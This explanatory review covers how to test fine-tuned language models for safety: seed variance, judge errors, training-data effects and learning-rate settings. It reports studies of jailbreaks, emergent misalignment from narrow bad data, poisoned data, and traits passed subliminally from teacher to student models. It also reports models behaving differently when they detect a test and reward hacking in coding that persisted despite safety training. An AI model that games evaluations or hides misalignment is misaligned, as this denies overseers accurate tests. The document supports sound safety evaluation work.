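A fine-tuned model's behavior depends on chance in its pretraining run as well as on the fine-tuning seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 pretraining runs, with three seeds for each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals. For each pair of models, they then correlated the success rates of the individual jailbreaks.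 The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two from different data.

Which jailbreaks work depends much more on the pretraining run than on its data. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27 per cent of pairs. The dataset mattered more for how often jailbreaks worked overall. By rough estimates, it accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. The models had only a billion weights each, but these results suggest that the effect of a setting on one base model may not hold for another.

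Recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a model. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from its own seed, the new models correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844 on average, barely more than models from a different seed. Small differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to change the course of training. An auditor who wants to repeat a safety test needs the saved weights as well as the seed.

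### How many runs are enough

The figures in this example are invented. A model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of 400 requests. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

That covers the luck of the requests and answers for a single model. Now suppose that an engineer trains three models with each of two settings, and that results with the same setting differ between seeds by a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

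√(3²/3 + 3²/3) ≈ 2.4 points.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.8 points, to either side of the estimate. If the new setting appears to raise the harmful-response rate by 3 points, the true effect could range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. This assumes that the engineer already knows the spread between seeds. If she has to estimate it from the same six models, the interval extends 6.8 points to either side.

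To plan a test that would suffice, Kaplan uses a common convention: a real effect should show up 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

seeds per setting = 2 × (2.8 × spread between seeds / smallest effect that matters)².

With a spread of 3 points, the numbers come out as follows.

| Seeds per setting | Standard error of the difference | Smallest effect the test reliably finds |
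|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |

Finding a 3-point effect therefore takes 32 training runs. That may be affordable for a small fine-tune. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, and 32 runs at that price would cost about $560. Doing 32 pretraining runs is infeasible, because pretraining a model with 7 billion weights just once takes about 15,000 processor-hours, according to figures that Chang and colleagues cite.

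Adding requests takes less compute than adding runs but helps less. In the example, random variation in the answers contributes at most 1.5 of the 3 points of spread. Even with unlimited requests, the spread would fall only to about 2.6 points, and the test would still need 12 seeds per setting.

The effect of seeds is easy to miss because most guides to the statistics of testing compare two finished models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that about 969 independent questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, under assumptions he considers reasonable. His method compares the two models question by question, which removes some of the noise without requiring more questions. But it tests only whether these two checkpoints differ. They may well differ because of their seeds, in which case a statistically significant result doesn't show that the setting had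 an effect.

Miller also warns that related questions, such as paraphrases of one request, are not independent. On one reading test, allowing for this tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that makes this correction, estimates how many questions a test needs, and adjusts for the number of comparisons. Without the last adjustment, testing 20 harmless settings at the usual 5 per cent level will produce one false alarm on average.

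A team that can't do enough runs should publish the smallest effect its test could have found. Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 points, so a result of "no significant change" would be weak reassurance. He also recommends a null test, which means questioning the same model twice and checking that the difference is near zero. When he did this for 40 versions of his models, the 95 per cent interval on his main measure excluded zero for two, the number expected by chance.

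### Temperature and repeated answers

A model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) put each of 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model. For one Llama model, a single answer's label matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

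Larsen concludes that testing each request once is not enough. That is right when the claim is about a particular request or when attackers can try again. A single test per request is less of a problem when comparing the average rates of two settings, because errors in both directions partly cancel and the standard error of 1.5 points already allows for them. The instability was also worst for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and it is debatable whether complying with those is harmful.

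Temperature 0 gives steadier results, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Testing a Llama model at 0 would have made it look slightly safer than it would be for users running it at 0.7.

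### Models of equal skill

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, with four adapter settings for each combination. They measured accuracy and harmfulness after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. If one setting makes a model learn faster than another, the two versions will be at different stages of learning after the same number of epochs, and that alone may explain a difference in safety.

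They argue that such comparisons should be tied to a target for task skill, and their SafeLoRA results show why. With ordinary adapters, an 8-billion-weight Llama model solved 68.5 per cent of school mathematics problems and gave harmful answers to 6.9 per cent of the safety questions. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers to 2.5 per cent, but it solved only 49.7 per cent of the problems, close to the 45.9 per cent solved before fine-tuning. Another SafeLoRA version solved 67.8 per cent and gave 3.2 per cent harmful answers. Comparing this version with the ordinary adapters is fairer because their mathematics scores are similar, and that comparison favours SafeLoRA.

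The same comparison can also give the opposite result. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with SafeLoRA was nearly as accurate as with ordinary adapters (75.9 per cent against 77.7) but gave harmful answers more often (9.7 per cent against 5.7). Vishnubhotla and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also introduces bias.

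When one version never reaches the agreed skill level, testers should report both accuracy and harmfulness and let whoever approves the setting decide the trade-off.

### Several tests, several judges and some reading

Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 safety questions from four sets and found that the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety could depend on the set. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the larger Llama model's harmful-response rate fell well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on 500 plainly harmful requests from another collection, BeaverTails. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would have missed the conflict, and averaging the results would hide it, so the test report should give each result separately.

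The judge's errors can depend on the setting. One of the datasets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a question about poisoning somebody isn't dangerous. The measured harmful-response rate rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent for this model and from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent for the larger Qwen model.

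Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, which is a good reason to keep one judge throughout an experiment. But the biases cancel only if they stay the same, and a setting that changes the length, format or coherence of the answers will also change the judge's errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring both safety and perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity suggests that the answers may be gibberish. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the task, which would be multiple-choice questions for a model like this one.

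Judges disagree even about ordinary prose. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labeled the same answers, and their agreement was about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements were partly systematic, since some judges check for compliance and others for listed kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields like finance.

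Jailbreaks make judges less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with thousands of human labels, and the judges did little better than chance. The comparison was hard because it covered only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. But Chang and colleagues also found a large error when they checked their judge by hand, and correcting it lowered the average success rate of their jailbreaks from 53 per cent to 28.

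Using one judge for refusals and another for harm helps, because a model can comply with a harmful request without writing anything harmful. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. A Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled. A Mistral model also fulfilled it, but with abuse.

No combination of judges replaces reading the answers, which is how Vishnubhotla and colleagues discovered the single letters. The sample has to be big enough. If one answer in 20 is garbled, a random sample of 15 will contain no garbled answers 46 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent of the time. It makes sense to read random answers from both versions, plus those on which the judges disagree. The readers shouldn't know which version produced each answer. Chang and colleagues' two readers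 worked this way on 1,200 responses and still disagreed fairly often, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a refusal.

### What such tests miss

A model's reasoning can hide a change in its alignment. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and asked it whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the right answer almost as often as a model trained on correct advice, and the 1.2-point gap was within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points, though the weights were the same. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a test should cover both modes.

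Question-and-answer tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in long agentic tasks, where a model works with tools over many steps. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat to earn rewards in coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. If a model will work as an agent, the test has to include agentic tasks, even though they cost more and leave money for fewer seeds.

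Some models recognise when they are being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can bias results in either direction, because a model may behave well when it knows it is being tested or badly when it believes the consequences are simulated. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since *SayDo* found that it had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model identified a simulation and went ahead anyway. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

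If a model can recognise that it is being tested, a comparison of two settings is less distorted when both versions of the model recognise the test equally often. A tester can check this roughly by counting how often each version's reasoning mentions a test. This check doesn't work for a model that recognises tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

Finally, small models may not show effects that appear in large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment with both seeds only in models of 235 and 671 billion weights. Fraser, Vishnubhotla, Chang and Larsen and their colleagues tested open models with no more than 12 billion. Kaplan's results with 8 and 9 billion weights show that small models can become misaligned too, but finding no misalignment in a small model doesn't show that the setting is safe for a large one. A sensible compromise is to screen settings on a small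 model with many seeds, then repeat the important comparisons at full size with as many runs as the budget allows.

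## Choosing the training data and its proportions

A reviewer with little time should probably start with the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, trained 17 models on datasets drawn from a pool of 32 and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Whether a misbehaviour increased depended more on the dataset than on the model or the kind of misbehaviour.

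Training examples change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention, and sometimes nothing in the text hints at this. Reading a dataset and removing whatever looks bad is still worth doing, but it can miss these effects.

### How narrow examples change behaviour elsewhere

The standard demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned, and some endorsed rule by AI or extremist politics. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

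*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching dataset had the same insecure answers as the harmful one, and only the requests differed. A filter that looks for security holes would therefore have treated both datasets alike.

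Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They think a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bringing out a malicious character makes the bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also brings out the character's other habits. To test this, they looked at GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One pattern appeared mainly when the text quoted morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

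In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested them on all 12. Misalignment carried over from one subject to another with little loss. It usually weakened when the task changed, except between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. A company that fine-tunes a model to give medical advice should therefore test its advice on money and sport as well as its other medical work.

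### Which sources to admit

A data source with no bad examples can still lead a model to give bad answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing research data. When asked about personal data, such as that of a mobile app's users, the models often gave the same advice, which was wrong in that context. Misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent. Examples about selecting farm animals by sex had a larger effect, raising misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent.

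General alignment tests barely detected either change. On open questions like those Betley and colleagues used, all these models gave misaligned answers at most 2 per cent of the time.

Bakman and colleagues built the training and test questions to resemble each other, so these rates are probably much higher than an ordinary project would see. But they also found the effect in Dolly, the public instruction set. They picked 391 examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

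Uniformity in the training data is another warning sign. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 2 that scored 3.3 per cent for harmfulness on their test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that all asked for lists. A content filter would have passed these examples, but they raised the score to 69.7 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples.

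### What to filter out

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset fixed at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with insecure code they appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad. At 5 per cent bad data, the answers still looked aligned, although the malicious-character pattern was already more active.

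The share of bad examples in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5 per cent of that data, about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect. Wang and colleagues' 5 per cent mixtures also contained about 300 bad examples, but alongside 5,700 good ones. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differ, but it suggests that removing good data can do as much damage as adding bad data. An agent that cuts a dataset to meet a deadline, as one did in PostTrainBench, could raise the share of bad examples without adding any.

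Some bad examples also matter more than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the direction in which it pushes the weights with the direction that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the data, chosen in different ways, and retrained with 12 seeds for each version.

| Fifth of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
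| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

WildGuard, a classifier that rates text for harm, was less useful here. Removing the fifth of the examples that it rated most harmful made no significant difference. When half the dataset was good advice, however, the classifier distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly. So a classifier of this kind is reasonable for finding bad examples but poor for ranking them. Influence scores computed with one model also worked less well on another, so a team that changes its base model can't assume that a filter based on the old scores still removes the right examples.

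A filter that leaves only the most potent bad examples may be worse than no filter. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that training on just the most influential 10 to 20 per cent of a mixed dataset can make a model substantially more malicious than training on all of it. Subtly wrong advice is a particular worry because it is much harder to spot than absurdly wrong advice and, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, caused slightly more misalignment.

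In pretraining, it is less clear that removing bad text is the right approach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that do. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The researchers had added synthetic documents to the training data about situations similar to some of the dilemmas, but not others.

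| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence, because a model could do well on the matching dilemmas by remembering similar stories. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds, so the rise from 45 to 51 may be chance, especially as it disappears in the other column. The falls to 9 and 6 are too large to dismiss as chance. They also persisted after post-training. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained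 on unfiltered data. Average scores across seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

The experiment suggests that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task, and the added documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about harmful text in general. With ordinary text generation, the least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on examples of refusals and on harmful material rewritten to explain the danger. A model trained without any dangerous requests may not recognise one. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering out some subjects, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning,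 because this knowledge could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

### How many safety examples to include

Fine-tuning mixtures usually include some examples of refusing harmful requests or handling them safely. These made up just under 4 per cent of Olmo 3's mixture. Experiments by Hsiung and colleagues give some idea of the effect of different shares. They fine-tuned Llama 2's base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a varying number of safety examples, then fine-tuned the result again on Alpaca, as a customer might. In some runs they added new safety examples, equal to 3 per cent of the dataset, to this second round. The last three columns of the table give harmfulness scores.

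| Safety examples in the first round | Approximate share | After the first round | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with 3% safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63.3% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 21.7% | 56.3% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 6.7% | 41.3% | 23.0% |
| 7,774 | 13% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% |

The second round of fine-tuning, on Alpaca, erased the entire benefit of a thousand safety examples. A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model should therefore measure refusals both before and after a typical customer's fine-tune. Adding safety examples to the second round cut harmfulness by a third or more in every row of the table, but the score never came near the 3.3 per cent of the best model before Alpaca.

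Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied which safety examples to use. They ranked the examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the later fine-tuning data. They expected refusals learned from similar data to be more fragile, because the later training would overwrite them. In the comparison that most favours this idea, 5,000 dissimilar examples led to a final score of 17.3 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for 5,000 similar ones.

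The other results provide weaker support. Without the extra 3 per cent, the gap between those two sets was only 5 points. With 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar one, which the theory doesn't predict. Similarity is worth considering when choosing between safety datasets, but these results don't justify rejecting a dataset because of it.

The subject of the safety examples is probably more important than their number. Bakman and colleagues tried to fix a privacy problem that appeared after fine-tuning by adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the original dataset, but these did not reliably help. Fifty examples of good answers about personal data returned the rate of privacy failures to its level before fine-tuning. It is hard to know in advance that privacy is the subject to cover.

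Tice and colleagues encountered the same mismatch. Their post-training data included about 150,000 safety examples in 2.15 million conversations, or 7 per cent, but these mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test dilemmas covered deception and the pursuit of power by the AI itself. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly more misaligned on those dilemmas during post-training. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a proposal that specifies "7 per cent safety data" unless it also lists the subjects.

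Good data can also repair some damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of their 12 combinations restored alignment. Wang and colleagues warn that retraining on good data may not work for other kinds of misalignment. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective.

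### When each kind of data comes

Training on the same data in a different order can produce a different model. Sam and colleagues varied when they introduced their rewritten texts and refusals during the pretraining of a model with 1.7 billion weights: at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when this data was introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. Among models later fine-tuned on harmless mathematics data, introducing it at about 20 per cent worked best.

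The result changed with the method of generating text. Some of the added texts carried a marker for harmful content, so the model could estimate how likely the marker was to come next. Sam and colleagues used this estimate to discard drafts that seemed likely to become harmful. That method worked best when the marked texts were included from the start, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

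An earlier start also meant more safety text in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that the models did not become steadily safer with more safety text, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But this result doesn't establish that 20 per cent is the right point for any other model.

Data added late in training can have a large effect. When Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2 per cent of the time. When they added ten times as many documents throughout training, the rate was 13.2 per cent. A developer can therefore try late additions on an existing base model instead of training a new one. Each such run took about 20,000 processor-hours in their experiments. Documents about misaligned AI also had more effect on the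 base model when they were added late. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training, which seems right on this evidence.

### Who or what wrote the synthetic text

Models now write much of the text that other models learn from, and a model's text can pass on its traits even when the text is unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only lists made of digits and simple punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

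Misalignment was passed on in the same way. The teacher model, which wrote the number lists, was a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 (the student) on the rest. Almost 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers.

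The figure was about 8 per cent for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, which are closer to what developers use. Cloud and colleagues had removed every wrong solution and every one that a language model judged even slightly suspicious. This filter removed 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's solutions but only 12 and 23 per cent of those by two aligned teachers. The remaining text looked harmless, but a reviewer who saw the removal rates would have had good reason to doubt the model that wrote it.

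The effect depends on the two models being closely related. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights, but not reliably between other pairs of different models. This suggests that the signal is not a hidden meaning in the text, since any capable model should have been able to pick that up.

Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer is almost unavoidable when teacher and student start from identical weights. The simplest case shows why. Suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jt. If the student takes one small step, of size ε, to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its weights move by εJᵀJt. The overlap between the two steps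 is then

(student's step) · t = ε‖Jt‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction and almost always moves partly along it. This holds for any inputs, such as lists of numbers or mathematics problems. The proof covers only a single small step, so the evidence that traits survive a full training run comes from the experiments.

A teacher model can pass on misalignment without writing any text. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own answers to harmless questions, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token. A Llama student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 67.2 per cent on average, compared with 57.6 per cent when it trained on the teacher's filtered text. When the questions were mathematics problems instead of general ones, the rate was only about 25 per cent.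 In a similar experiment with a Qwen model, filtering out the student's misaligned answers during training did not help.

Askin and colleagues also used different models to supervise the student and to write its training text. One model was misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summarising sport. When the medical model supervised a student on text written by the sport model, 61.5 per cent of the student's medical tutoring was misaligned. When the models swapped roles, only 5.0 per cent was. The teacher largely determined where the misalignment appeared, and the text affected how much of it the student picked up.

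Developers still need not avoid a model's own writing, which was the safer training data in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. A closely related model's writing is also suitable if that model is well aligned, but not otherwise, so choosing the teacher model is a safety decision. In PostTrainBench, the agents made that decision themselves.

### What reading the data cannot settle

Chen and colleagues tested whether forecasters can predict misalignment by reading training data. Each forecaster saw a description of the model, part of the dataset and the definition of a misbehaviour, then estimated the chance that fine-tuning would increase it. A forecaster's score was the probability that it gave a higher estimate to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

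A purpose-built system did better, at 0.80. One model searches the dataset and reports patterns that might corrupt a model trained on it, and another rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns encourage misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually is and how often the model showed it before training. Chen and colleagues used the system to filter a public set of conversations that had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the filtered data did better on multiple-choice tests, but in long, realistic conversations the improvement was within the error bars. Such forecasts can't yet replace testing, but they can help a reviewer decide which datasets to test first.

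A determined adversary increases the risk, because data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### Checking a proposed mixture

A reviewer can ask for six things before approving a mixture, whether a person or an agent proposed it.

| Item | What the proposal should give | Reasons to look more closely |
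|---|---|---|
| Sources | The name and version of each source, and the task it teaches | The source is new or very uniform, or it teaches a habit that would be wrong elsewhere |
| Shares | Examples and tokens from each source, counting repeats, with the subjects of the safety examples | A doubtful source has grown relative to the rest, even if its size is unchanged |
| Changes from the last run | Every addition, removal and change of order | The only reason given is a higher task score |
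| Filters | The rule or classifier, the amount removed from each source, and a sample of what remains | The filter removes far more from one source than from similar ones |
| Author of synthetic text | The model that wrote or scored it, that model's base model, and its alignment test results | The author is a close relative of the model in training, and nobody has tested its alignment |
| Small trial run | Harmful-response rates and misaligned answers for the old and new mixtures, with several seeds | The trial used another base model or different shares |

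Of these items, only the trial can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for in the text. A fine-tuning trial can be small, since Bakman and colleagues' models changed markedly after 1,000 examples. It should keep the proposed data proportions and use the actual base model, because both subliminal learning and the influence of individual examples depend on the model. Besides making the usual harmful requests, testers should request the same task on other subjects and ask questions where each new source's habits would be the wrong response. For example, if a source teaches a model to recommend sharing data, they should include some questions about medical records.

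A clean trial result is weaker evidence when the suspected share of bad data is small. With 5 per cent bad data, Wang and colleagues' models passed every question, although the malicious-character pattern in their activations was already rising. A team with access to the model's activations can look for such a pattern directly. Otherwise, it can run a second trial with the doubtful source at several times its proposed share, which should make any effect easier to see.

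## Setting the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs

Once the data is fixed, the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs determine how strongly a model learns from it. All four agent systems compared earlier let the agent choose these settings. Careful choices can preserve refusals when the data is harmless, but seem to help much less when training on the data teaches the model bad behaviour.

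### How the three settings combine

For a batch of B examples, the optimiser's adjustment follows this rule:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the B examples)

η is the learning rate, and the minus sign is there because the gradient points towards higher loss. With N examples, E epochs and a batch size of B, a run takes E × N / B steps. Three epochs over 52,000 examples take 9,750 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 1,220 at 128.

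Most fine-tuning runs use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly η at most in one step. The furthest that a weight can travel is then about

η × steps = η × E × N / B.

At a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, this comes to 0.195 for the smaller batch and 0.024 for the larger one. Few weights move that far, because successive steps partly cancel. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, and the weights would move about 2.8 times as far with the smaller batch as with the larger one, instead of eight times.

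Batch size is easy to misread in a configuration file. An auditor needs to know how many examples contribute to each step, but the file often lists only the number per processor. If that number is 8, and the run uses two processors and adds up gradients over four batches before each step (gradient accumulation), 64 examples contribute to each step.

### Harmless data and large steps

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the chat models Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave each model 330 requests that break Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. One epoch of Alpaca raised Llama's harmful-response rate from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. The increases were slightly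 smaller with Dolly.

The initial Llama runs used one epoch of Alpaca, with the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. Later runs used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, also for one epoch.

| Batch size | Steps (approximate) | Harmful responses at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Harmful responses at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
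| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate added 16 to 23 points at every batch size, well above the nine-point gap that Fraser and colleagues saw from changing only the seed. The effect of batch size is less certain, since at the lower learning rate it was only about 8 points, which could be luck.

Training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128 produced a more harmful model than training at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16 (34.2 per cent against 23.6), even though each weight could move at most about 0.02, a third as far. Large steps seem to do damage that a longer series of small steps does not, so a limit on how far weights can move in total can't replace a limit on the learning rate.

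Experiments with harmless examples chosen because they tend to weaken refusals gave similar results. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on 100 selected mathematics problems did more harm at batch sizes of 10 and 20 than at 50. But 100 examples give ten steps per epoch at a batch size of 10 and only two at 50, so the model trained at 50 may simply have learned less.

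The number of epochs has no consistent effect on harmfulness. Qi and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful answers to 16.1, 16.7 and 13.0 per cent of requests after one, three and five epochs of training on Alpaca, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8 to 23.0 per cent. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. Fraser and colleagues cite another study in which harmfulness generally rose with more epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness rose and then fell, which is a reason to compare checkpoints saved during training.

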